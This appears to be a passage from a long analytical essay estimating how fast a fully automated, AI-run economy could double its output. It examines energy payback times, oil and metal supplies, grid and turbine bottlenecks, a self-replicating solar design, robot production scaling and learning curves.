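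A more detailed input-output model would also help. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's economy using only 71 industries, one of which combines chips with computers and other electronics. Its sector results cover machinery, metals, construction and utilities, so they don't test whether advanced chips would delay growth in other industries. Binder said that he hadn't investigated chips in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. Looking for one would require separate figures for fabs, lithography machines and the specialised parts inside them, including how much capital each needs and how long each takes to expand.

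ASML's response to sustained high demand would test whether money can overcome the delays. If its output of EUV machines doubled within a year or two, the critic's argument would be much weaker. If output rose by only 10% a year despite full order books, chipmakers would have to rely on older processes or get many more chips from each machine.

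## Power, fuels and materials

Chips need electricity to run, and the fabs, steelworks and robots involved in making them need energy too. If output doubles every month, the energy supply has to double nearly as often, and existing power plants have to supply the energy to build new ones.

### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy source needs to deliver as much energy as its builders spent on it. Suppose a solar farm delivers one gigawatt-hour a year, and mining, smelting, manufacturing and installation used one gigawatt-hour. Its payback time is one year. If the owner spends all its output on building more farms of the same kind, capacity grows at a continuous rate of 1 a year. In general,

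growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

An economy that runs on one energy source cannot keep doubling in less than 0.693 times that source's payback time, however cheap everything else becomes. If the payback time is a year, each doubling takes at least 8.3 months. Yearly doubling requires a payback time of at most about 17 months, and monthly doubling requires at most about 44 days.

Even a payback time of 44 days is short enough only if all the energy goes into building more of the source, which leaves none for running chips. If half the energy went to other uses, the payback time would have to be 22 days. Energy spent long before a plant starts up also slows growth more than energy spent later, as in the lag equation.

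Large solar farms with silicon panels now take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to build them. Binder compared published estimates and found that around a year is typical of present-day energy sources generally. The estimates are hard to compare exactly because some studies count the electricity a plant delivers, while others count the heat a power station would have needed to generate that electricity, which makes the time look shorter.

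Binder also calculates payback times from the input-output tables, counting indirect uses such as the electricity that went into the steel for a panel factory's machines. He measures each industry's payback in its own product. He assumes that robots and computers do all the work, factories run at emergency utilisation, and nobody buys equipment that only human staff need.

| Industry | Payback time | Shortest possible doubling time for that industry |
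|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 28 days |
| Electricity, present mix of power plants | 30 days | 21 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 13 days |
| Electricity, all from solar panels | 19 months | 13 months |

The fossil-fuel industries therefore just pass the 44-day test, although Binder's summary figure of around a year suggests they would fail it. This is probably partly because a gas-fired power station gets most of its energy from its fuel, and the tables treat drilling for that fuel as a separate industry. Solar panels have to make up for everything put into them from their own output, and they miss the target by a factor of 13.

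Each limit assumes that an industry gets everything except its own product for free, so passing the test is not enough. When all the industries have to supply one another, Binder's growth rate for the whole economy is 1.15 a year with the present power mix, a doubling time of seven months before construction delays. Making energy free would raise the rate only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because factories and machinery would then be the main constraint.

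With solar power, the growth rate falls to 0.48 per year and the doubling time rises to 17 months. About three-quarters of the electricity (the growth rate multiplied by the payback time) then goes into reproducing the power supply.

### Oil and its replacements

Fossil fuels allow faster growth than current solar panels, but an economy that kept doubling could not rely on them for long. Coal would last through many doublings, though burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. Oil would run short much sooner.

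*The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the world has extracted about 1,570 billion barrels of oil and could recover another 1,500 billion. Roughly 500 billion of the barrels already used went into making today's buildings and equipment. Doubling this capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion more, including fuel burned for other purposes in the meantime. A fivefold expansion would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, more than could still be recovered. Natural gas could support an eightfold to tenfold expansion before geology became a serious limit.

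At one doubling a month, pumping oil fast enough would be a problem even before it ran out. Quadrupling the capital stock would take two months and about 1,500 billion barrels for construction alone, so producers would have to pump 25 billion barrels a day, 250 times as much as now. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and gas, which could stretch the supply, but doing so on this scale would require new plants and still produce emissions.

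Binder estimates how an economy would grow without fossil fuels by replacing the whole electricity supply with one technology at a time. He takes present and projected costs from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory and divides them among products such as steel, electronics and construction. He also converts industry's fuel use to electricity, replacing every three units of fuel with one unit of electricity because electric motors waste less energy than engines. This raises electricity demand by 42%. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times in months, assuming emergency utilisation and excluding construction delays.

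| Energy source | 2023 costs | Projected 2030 costs | Projected 2035 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, no storage | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Wind | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Nuclear | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Fossil fuels, present extraction costs | 11 | – | – |
| Fossil fuels, oil and gas extraction needing five times the capital | 14 | – | – |

Storage makes a large difference. Solar without batteries looks almost as good as fossil fuels, but factories could run only in daylight, which conflicts with the assumption that they work around the clock. Four hours of battery storage would not last through a night, and Binder accepts that a reliable solar grid needs more. His figures also leave out new transmission lines and backup plants. A real grid would mix several sources, which would reduce the need for storage.

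Binder concludes that, at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. This fits poorly with his main range of nine to 14 months, which is meant to cover both poorer ores and the switch to renewable power. He allows for both by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers the growth rate at emergency utilisation from 0.79 to 0.70. But his calculations for solar with batteries and for nuclear power give growth rates of about 0.45 and 0.50, even at projected 2030 costs. The shorter range is therefore best read as a forecast for an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels or gets much cheaper clean power.

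### Copper and aluminium

Metals differ from oil because most of what miners have extracted is still in use. Doubling the world's stock of wires, motors and pipes would therefore require about as much copper as people have ever mined, roughly 800 million tonnes.

Miners take the best ore first. The average copper ore contained about 2% metal in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. If the grade halves, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, so it needs about twice the equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this rule to surveys of known deposits:

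| Size of economy | Copper content of the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's |
| 5 times today's | 0.25% | 2 times |
| 10 times today's | 0.15% | 3.3 times |

Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. An economy that still used as much copper per unit of output as today would approach this threshold after three or four doublings.

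Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much, and most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large as those wound with copper. Aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust, so the main cost is the electricity for smelting, which takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours a tonne. Even if all 23 million tonnes of copper mined each year went into wiring, smelting enough aluminium to replace it would take about 170 terawatt-hours, or less than 1% of the world's electricity.

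Iron matters more to a fast-growing economy because steel goes into almost everything it builds. The poorest iron ores in use contain about half as much metal as the richest, so even a tenfold expansion would raise the equipment needed per tonne by no more than 40%. Binder estimates that poorer ores of all kinds would lower the growth rate by only 0.02 a year, which adds just over a week to a doubling time of ten or eleven months. He thinks even this is too high, because it assumes that manufacturers never switch to cheaper materials.

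Nickel, cobalt and some rare earths would become scarce sooner. Dysprosium, which is used in heat-resistant magnets, occurs mixed with much larger amounts of other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted. Motors can work without these magnets, but they perform worse.

Davidson and Hadshar also doubt that resources would stop growth. They argue in *The industrial explosion* that shortages have never capped economic growth because people found substitutes, used less or mined better. This is good evidence that resources would not stop an economy from doubling every few years, but weaker evidence for monthly doubling, since past substitutions usually had years or decades to spread. To double the world's copper stock in one month, miners would have to extract 35 years' worth of present production. The ore exists, but today's mines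 and smelters could not extract and refine it that quickly.

### Power plants, grid connections and data centres

Expanding the power supply now takes longer than building the data centres that use it. According to Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to design and build, but new generating capacity takes several years. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* projects that gas turbines and engines will supply most new AI demand within two to five years. It estimates that new nuclear plants would take five to ten years, as would the transmission lines needed to bring in power from large solar farms.

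A shortage of turbines causes much of the delay for gas power. In 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported waits of several years for new turbines, which could delay the opening of some power stations until after 2030. Waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years. Like other order backlogs, these waits would slow the first years of expansion more than they would reduce the growth rate an economy could eventually sustain.

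Solar farms with batteries are quicker to build than nuclear plants, often taking one to two years once they have permits and a grid connection. Crews can switch on one part while they build the next, so the average panel sits idle for much less than the full construction time. A nuclear plant produces nothing until the whole reactor is ready. If it took five years to build and its owners spent evenly throughout, an economy doubling yearly would need about nine times as much nuclear capital as the payback time alone implies. With monthly doubling, the multiple would be about 28 million billion. Binder's comparison between energy sources omits these delays, so the small advantage it gives nuclear power over solar with batteries would probably disappear in practice.

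Transmission can take longer than any of this. The IEA gives four to eight years for a new line in advanced economies. Knowledge Problem gives seven to ten years or more and attributes the time to permits, route planning, environmental reviews and lawsuits. Robots could put up the towers faster, but most of these years pass before construction begins. A fast-growing economy would have to change the rules or build its factories next to its power plants, as some data centre developers have begun to do.

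Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. The IEA's base case from that year projects about 945 in 2030, or one doubling in roughly five years. The world generates about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year, 64 times as much as data centres use. If their consumption doubled every month, it would equal all of the world's present generation after six months, and builders would have to add as much generating capacity as exists today during the seventh.

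The number of digital workers the world's electricity could support depends on how much computing power each one needs. At Carlsmith's central estimate, a mind on present hardware uses about 0.4 kilowatts, so the world's electricity could run nearly nine billion minds around the clock if it had no other use. If each mind needed the most computing power he finds plausible, it could run about 90 million, not counting cooling. More efficient chips would raise both numbers but would not reduce the power that smelters and machine tools need.

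In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, electricity is one of the slowest outputs to expand. Existing power plants are poorly suited to rapid growth because they are designed to last for decades.

### A solar grid designed to copy itself

A solar panel that lasts 25 years needs glass and a strong frame, but a fast-growing economy gains little from durable equipment. Binder therefore designed a solar power system that lasts only one year and uses as little material as possible. He allows for decades of engineering progress but excludes machines that build things atom by atom.

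The panel is a thin plastic film that robots would unroll over the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystalline material, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Each square metre of panel weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4 megajoules to make.

At a sunny site, sunlight averages about 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Binder assumes that the film converts 25% of this into electricity, and that dirt, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth. This leaves 40 watts per square metre, so the panel generates as much energy as was used to make it in about 28 hours.

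The rest of the system takes longer to pay back than the panels, especially if power must be transmitted over long distances. Binder includes converters, aluminium transmission lines on steel towers, and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. The batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but most of their weight is cheap ore. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, the payback time is about ten days, of which the panels account for only a sixth.

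The ten-day figure covers the energy for making and installing the system, but not for building the factories that produce it. Today that omission would matter little, because a factory's construction energy is spread over decades of output. But in a fast-growing economy with growth rate g, the average machine has been running for only 1/g, so each product accounts for much more of the energy used to build the machine.

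Binder estimates, for example, that an aluminium smelting cell designed to last a year would take 2,600 gigajoules to build. The aluminium it produces in that year takes about 62,000 gigajoules to make, so about 16 days of production would use as much energy as building the cell. In an economy that doubled every two weeks, building the cells would add substantially to the energy needed for aluminium production.

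Adding up such costs for 36 processes gives a payback time that rises with the growth rate. For the 1,000-kilometre system with storage, it is

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

where g is the growth rate per day. At the fastest possible rate, g multiplied by the payback time equals 1. Solving 10.4g + 154g² = 1 gives about 0.054 a day, or 20 a year, which is a doubling time of 13 days. Binder then adds the time needed to process materials, build factories and wait for the first sunrise. He obtains these figures for four designs:

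| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling time including factories | Doubling time including factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

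Even if materials took 12 days to move between production stages, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month. Binder also models the 1,000-kilometre system with storage that uses as much factory capital as present-day industry does. The doubling time is then 32 days before delays, slightly too slow for monthly doubling.

These figures are the best evidence that energy need not prevent monthly doubling. By Binder's formula, a power system that doubled every month would use about a third of its output to reproduce itself and its factories. The payback time could therefore be twice his estimate and still leave some energy for other uses, although delays would reduce this surplus.

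The design exists only as a calculation. Laboratory cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency, but manufacturers do not yet mass-produce them. The design requires the battery's catalyst to last a year, but experiments have run it for only hundreds of hours. Binder used the AI system Claude to help with the design, to size most of the factories and to estimate how long they would take to build. He warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but expects payback to remain around ten days because no single component dominates the cost.

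The energy needed to make the materials has less room to fall. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum. If every material reached its chemical limit, the payback time would fall from ten days to about three. Most of the improvement over present solar farms comes from using much less material, which is why durability matters so much.

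Demand for caesium and iodine, both used in the perovskite, would exceed known reserves by the time the system supplied about 100 terawatts, five to six times present human energy use. Producers could get iodine from seawater at higher cost, and engineers could probably find a perovskite without caesium. Known copper reserves would last until the system supplied about 1,000 terawatts.

A fast-growing solar grid would also need the rest of industry to keep up. Binder thinks mining and smelting could, but is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and are much harder to analyse from basic physics.

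### How long doubling could continue on Earth

Any such growth would soon approach the planet's limits. People use energy at a rate of 18 to 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly 10,000 times as much. Energy use would reach that level after about 13 doublings.

Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* calculates that energy use would match incoming sunlight in about 400 years if it kept growing tenfold each century. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that the time left before reaching this limit is inversely proportional to the growth rate. It suggests that AI could raise the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. If total energy use grew at those rates, it would reach the limit in about 300 years at 3% and 60 years at 15%. It would take 13 years if energy use doubled every year, and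 13 months if it doubled every month.

Several other limits come earlier:

| Level of energy use | Multiple of present use | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
| Waste heat matches the present warming effect of human emissions | About 85 | 6 to 7 |
| Binder's solar panels cover all land | About 330 | 8 to 9 |
| Energy use equals all sunlight reaching Earth | About 10,000 | 13 |

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. This heat currently contributes much less to warming than greenhouse gases do. Together with other emissions, those gases trap roughly 3 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, or about 1,500 terawatts in total, which is 85 times present energy use. According to Energy Central, the surface would reach the boiling point of water if energy use equalled incoming sunlight. A simple radiation calculation gives a slightly lower temperature, between 85 and 95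 °C, before counting the effects of extra water vapour.

Solar power adds less heat than nuclear or fossil energy when the panels sit on dark ground, which would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. On bright desert sand, dark panels could add roughly as much heat as they deliver in electricity. The oceans take decades to warm fully, so an economy that doubled monthly could pass the first row of the table long before the worst of the warming arrived.

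Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The industrial explosion* that world energy use could grow by three to four orders of magnitude, or ten to 13 doublings. Even the lower figure is more than Binder's solar panels could supply if they covered all the world's land. Exceeding that supply would require panels at sea, more efficient cells or another energy source. Better energy efficiency would allow output to grow somewhat more than energy use, but bulk metal production can only become twice as efficient, which would add one doubling. Computing has more room to improve.

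The number of doublings also depends on where the count starts. If the whole present economy began to double every month, it would run out of land for solar panels in less than nine months, and its power use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in just over a year. Growth that started from the power data centres use today, about 55 gigawatts, could continue for nearly 22 months before reaching that sunlight limit. These times are close to Hanson's estimate that the em era would last a year or two, although he based it on past growth eras rather than energy.

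## The first doublings from today's economy

Binder's estimates of yearly doubling times apply to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes mostly consumer goods and services, and very little machinery. Restaurants and clothing shops can't supply machine tools, and the firms that make machine tools need more of them to expand, so the first doubling would take longer than later ones. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double after AI became able to do human work, and about two more to double again.

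### Growing from a small automated sector

Binder begins with a simple model. Each year investors put a fraction f of present GDP into factories that robots run without human help. These factories reinvest everything they make, so their capital K grows at the self-reproduction rate g, and outside investors keep adding to it:

yearly increase in K = g × K + f × Y

Y is present GDP, which the model holds constant. If the automated sector starts from nothing, its capital after t years is

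K = (f × Y ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the rest of the economy. If a dollar of yearly output requires c dollars of capital, this happens when K equals c × Y, which gives

t = ln(1 + g × c ÷ f) ÷ g

The United States spends about 13% of GDP on new structures, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on f, since robot factories could use little of the rest of the country's output. At 13%, total output doubles in about five years. At 0.1%, it takes about twelve years. A growth rate of 0.6 a year and $3 of capital per dollar of output give similar results, 4.5 and 12.5 years. The amount invested matters so little because halving a small investment delays the automated sector by only one doubling, or about 14 months.

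The 13% is generous. Much of that spending now replaces worn-out buildings and equipment, so diverting all of it would shrink the rest of the economy, which the model assumes stays the same size. But the $3 may be too high, because it suits a sector that reproduces today's mix of goods, including housing. A sector that grew at 0.6 a year by making only machines would have to produce at least 60 cents of equipment a year per dollar of capital, so c could be no more than about 1.7. The first doubling would then take 3.6 years.

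With c at that limit, the automated sector catches up with the rest of the economy after about three of its own doublings if investors commit 13% of GDP, or ten if they commit 0.1%. If the sector could double every month, catching up would take only three to ten months. The start is therefore slow mainly because present-day equipment reproduces slowly. A faster technology would shorten the start too, but present-day factories would have to build its first generation.

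### Rebuilding the economy industry by industry

In the simple model, investors can turn money into whatever equipment they need. In practice, they would soon bid against one another for machines from the same few makers. Binder therefore built a second model with 71 industries, based on the 2017 input-output tables.

An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its equipment allows. Each industry's output must cover what other industries use up and what households consume, and only the remainder can replace or expand capital. Household consumption and net exports stay at today's levels.

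The planner tries to reach the fastest-growing mix of industries as soon as possible. According to the turnpike theorem, a result in growth theory, other goals would lead to nearly the same plan. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in twenty years would spend most of that time expanding the industries that make machines, then switch to shoes near the end.

Industries grow at such different rates that the economy as a whole has no single doubling date. Binder follows utilities, which supply electricity, gas and water, because all production needs energy. The table shows the number of years from the start of full automation until utilities reach each multiple of today's output, assuming new plants start work as soon as investors pay for them.

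| Assumptions | Twice | Four times | Eight times | Eventual doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, plants run as now | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| The same costs, emergency utilisation | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 | 1.0 |

In the last row, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. By then the economy has nearly reached its fastest-growing mix. Paying for robots and computing makes little difference, but running plants for longer hours shortens the first doubling by almost two years.

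Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes little of them relative to what rapid growth requires. The planner can double machinery output by moving a small share of the economy's steel and builders into it. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities come last because they are already large, which leaves less spare output to redirect. Power stations also need a lot of capital for each dollar of electricity produced. Machine-tool output could double in half a year while the power supply was still years from doubling.

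### Construction lags, consumption and old factories

With construction delays close to those in Binder's main estimates, the first doubling of utilities takes about four years instead of 2.4. He also limits the share of GDP that goes into investment and keeps everyone's consumption at or above today's level. The next table shows how many years utilities take, at emergency utilisation, to reach two and four times today's output.

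| Construction lag | Up to 50% of GDP invested | Up to 30% of GDP invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6, then 4.5 | 3.8, then 6.6 |
| Six months | 4.3, then 6.6 | 5.3, then 8.5 |
| One year | 5.8, then 8.4 | 6.7, then more than 10 |

Investing more than about 70% of GDP brings no further gain, because machine makers and builders are already expanding as fast as they can. Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. That depends on robots building much faster than today's builders, who need several years to plan and build new generating capacity in the United States. Without such robots, even the bottom row may be optimistic.

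People would probably want to get richer during the transition. In one version, consumption grows steadily after a one-year wait, and the first doubling takes 3.2 years instead of 2.4 without construction lags. Binder had to include the wait because several industries now sell their entire surplus to consumers, leaving none for expansion.

The country has about $50 trillion of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, but letting the planner dismantle them for parts saves a few months at most. This is because most of them are used to make things people still need, and much of the rest is housing.

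### How fast robot production could grow

At emergency utilisation, Binder's model projects more than 20 million robots in about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) approach the same question from current production and parts supply.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 |
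|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Drone | 16 million | 33 months |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 98 months |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable. It starts from a tiny number, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because the machines can't yet do much useful work. The trend for robotic arms understates potential growth, since a robot that could replace most manual workers would sell far better than any arm does now.

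To see how such demand might affect production, Denain and Rivière looked at industries that governments expanded in wartime. They give the factor by which yearly production grew before and after the demand shock. The last column converts the factor after the shock into a doubling time.

| Product | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
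| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months |

None of these industries came close to doubling every month, even though wartime governments could redirect whole industries and car makers converted their plants. The industries also drew steel, power and machine tools from a much larger economy. But they relied on human workers, and demand for a general-purpose robot could be larger than demand for any of their products. Denain and Rivière conclude that a similar shock might bring doubling times down to 10–16 months for established types of robot and 5–8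 months for four-legged ones.

Most robot parts are plentiful; the world makes seven billion cameras a year. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that trades a motor's speed for enough force to move a limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including about six planetary reducers. Manufacturers make about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they were used for nothing else. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. But making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or nanometre precision of chipmaking, and Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

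Factories are the other limit. A new plant takes six to nine months to build in China if cost is not a constraint, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant there may be quicker, taking six to ten months. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They find 5–10 million plausible, and think more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

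Binder describes his model as broadly comparable with this report. If production doubles every year, manufacturers would need to make about seven million robots a year by the end of the third year to have 20 million after four. That is more than twice the rate Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, but within the range they consider plausible. Their estimate covers only humanoids and assumes that ordinary people run the factories, so production could reach the required rate if robots helped to build other robots.

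In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd suggests much larger numbers. Car makers produce about 90 million cars a year, with a total weight of 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half the capacity is lost in conversion, the same plants could make roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. Todd calculates that without converting car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of annual doubling. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up two to ten times faster than past ones.

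A robot's weight is a poor guide to how hard it is to make, though. A billion humanoids would need about six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times present production. One commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up?* thought robot production might grow tenfold every year, as combat aircraft production briefly did in the Second World War. Todd replied that aircraft production did not keep growing that fast for five years.

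Converting car plants would also do little to shorten the wider economy's doubling time. It would provide robots sooner, but the power supply is the slowest industry in Binder's model.

### Solar panels and electric cars

Recent figures for solar panels and electric cars show slower growth than the two-year doublings that Davidson and Hadshar cite in *The industrial explosion*. Jäger-Waldau's *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (2026) estimates that solar cell production grew by 29.6% a year from 2014 to 2025, which is a doubling time of 2.7 years. Total installed capacity did double in two years, from one terawatt to two by November 2024, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. But growth in the annual solar market fell from 93% in 2023 to about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, according to IEA PVPS's *Snapshot of Global PV Markets* (2026).

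A lack of manufacturing capacity didn't cause this slowdown. At the end of 2025 the world's factories could make 1,584 gigawatts of solar cells a year, 80% more than they produced, although Jäger-Waldau notes that some production lines are too old to compete. In a growing number of countries, permits and grid connections now hold back solar projects more than the cost of panels does, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). An automated economy might be able to make panels much faster than this record suggests, but it would still have to connect them to the grid.

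Electric car sales have grown linearly rather than exponentially. IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that sales passed 20 million in 2025, after rising by about 3.5 million in each of the past five years. At that pace, the latest doubling took about three years and the next would take nearly six. Demand for cars eventually saturates, but this is less of a problem for machines that mainly produce more machines. Two years is therefore a reasonable doubling time for a popular product's early growth, but it doesn't show how fast every industry could expand together.

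### When AI directs human workers

AI might raise physical output before robots can replace manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine people wearing phones or other sensors so that an AI can watch them work and advise them as they go. AI could also redesign factory processes and coordinate large projects. This stage needs no new robots, so it could begin earlier than full automation.

*The industrial explosion* multiplies its twofold gain for workers by its threefold gain for firms, then by another two because people who lost office jobs to AI could double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which the paper rounds to ten. According to its online summary, physical output could grow tenfold within a few years.

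Some evidence supports the first two factors, but the third is a guess. One study of mostly manual jobs implies that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, a level fewer than one in 700 reach, produces 1.6 times the average. Another gives 1.9 times. For firms, an improvement of two standard deviations corresponds to between 1.7 and 3.7 times the productivity.

Multiplying the gains from better workers by the gains from better firms probably counts some gains twice, because the best firms do well partly by employing good workers. Extra workers also need equipment. In Erdil and Besiroglu's production function, doubling the workforce without adding capital raises output by only 62%.

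Energy is a more serious obstacle. In Binder's fastest scenario, where robots already do all the work, the power supply would take over five years to grow tenfold, which is more than three doublings. Factories could reach ten times their output sooner only if they used much less energy and material per product. Davidson and Hadshar say they are uncertain how large these efficiency gains would be. Tenfold growth in physical output within a few years looks very unlikely.

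A smaller gain could still shorten the first doubling. Binder expects an investment boom to raise machinery prices at first, leading idle factories to restart and more people to take factory jobs. Good supervision by AI would make those new workers productive sooner, and they could build the first automated plants.

### What could delay or shorten the first doubling

Binder's planner begins with a mature automated economy, in which investors move their money at once and builders already know how to work with robots. In reality, investors might wait to see whether the first robot factories made money, and the first construction projects would probably take longer than later ones. Binder acknowledges both delays but doesn't estimate them.

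Self-driving cars give some idea of how long the first doublings could last. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* says that Waymo, Google's sister company, basically has working technology but still needs years to build enough cars and obtain approval. Many industrial buyers want robots that work 99.99% of the time, because a stopped production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. The robot maker Agility has demonstrated that reliability in some specific applications, but not for general-purpose work.

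The model also leaves out permits and assumes that its planner never builds the wrong factory. A few years of slow adoption would lengthen the first doubling. Binder argues that those years hardly matter when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable when forecasting the date of an industrial explosion. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the work, and the person who shared the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum thought it showed that such an explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. The transition model finds the fastest path that existing methods allow, and real investors would probably take a slower one.

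An earlier shift towards automation would shorten the first doubling. The economy of 2017 had few robots and little AI computing, but Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital investment in 2025, with forecasts of roughly double that for 2026. Much of the industry's new investment goes into data centres, which don't make machine tools, although their demand for electricity encourages suppliers to expand the power supply. In the simple model with 13% of GDP invested, starting with a tenth of the necessary automated capital would cut the first doubling from 4.5 years to about three.

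## Technology that might bring doubling down to weeks

If existing methods can double an economy every four months at best, monthly doubling would require better technology. There is some reason to expect such improvements, because goods usually get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, small machines often finish a job sooner than large ones, and some animals double their numbers in days.

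### Learning curves

In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Economists call this a learning curve. If a robot costs $100,000 and the cost halves every three doublings, it will cost $25,000 after six doublings. Davidson and Hadshar reason that robots can multiply twice as fast each time the cost of making them halves.

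They found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they collected estimates from other industries:

| Industry | Doublings needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Farming | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The last three rows measure cumulative research spending, not units produced. Davidson and Hadshar judge from this table that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

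To get from yearly to monthly doubling, the growth rate has to rise twelvefold, which means doubling between three and four times. If costs halve every three doublings of the economy, each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. Starting from a year, successive doublings take 12, 9.5, 7.6, 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4, 1.9, 1.5 and 1.2 months. Those eleven doublings take about four and a half years, and the twelfth takes slightly less than a month. The next table repeats the calculation for other learning curves.

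| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doublings before monthly growth | Time taken | Expansion by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 years | 16 times |
| 3 | 11 | 4.5 years | 2,000 times |
| 5 | 18 | 7.1 years | 260,000 times |
| 10 | 36 | 13.7 years | 69 billion times |

Reaching monthly doubling would take surprisingly little time, even though the world's stock of robots last took six years to double. The amount the economy would have to grow first is a bigger problem. Starting from today's whole economy, solar panels would cover all land after eight or nine doublings. Unless the economy used much less energy per unit of output, costs would have to halve about every 2.3 doublings for it to reach monthly doubling before it ran out of land for panels.

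Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots have been made so far. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion, if each used 100 watts as a human body does. That is a billion times as many, or about 30 doublings. By then the doubling time would be a few days if costs halved every five doublings, a few hours if they halved every three, and less than a second if they halved every one. The last result is absurd, which suggests that learning curves cannot hold over such a long range.

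Only products that are still rare can double in number 30 times, which is about a billionfold increase. The world has no room for a billion times as many steelworks or power stations as it has now. Cheaper robots alone would also do little to speed up the growth of Binder's economy, which consists mostly of other equipment.

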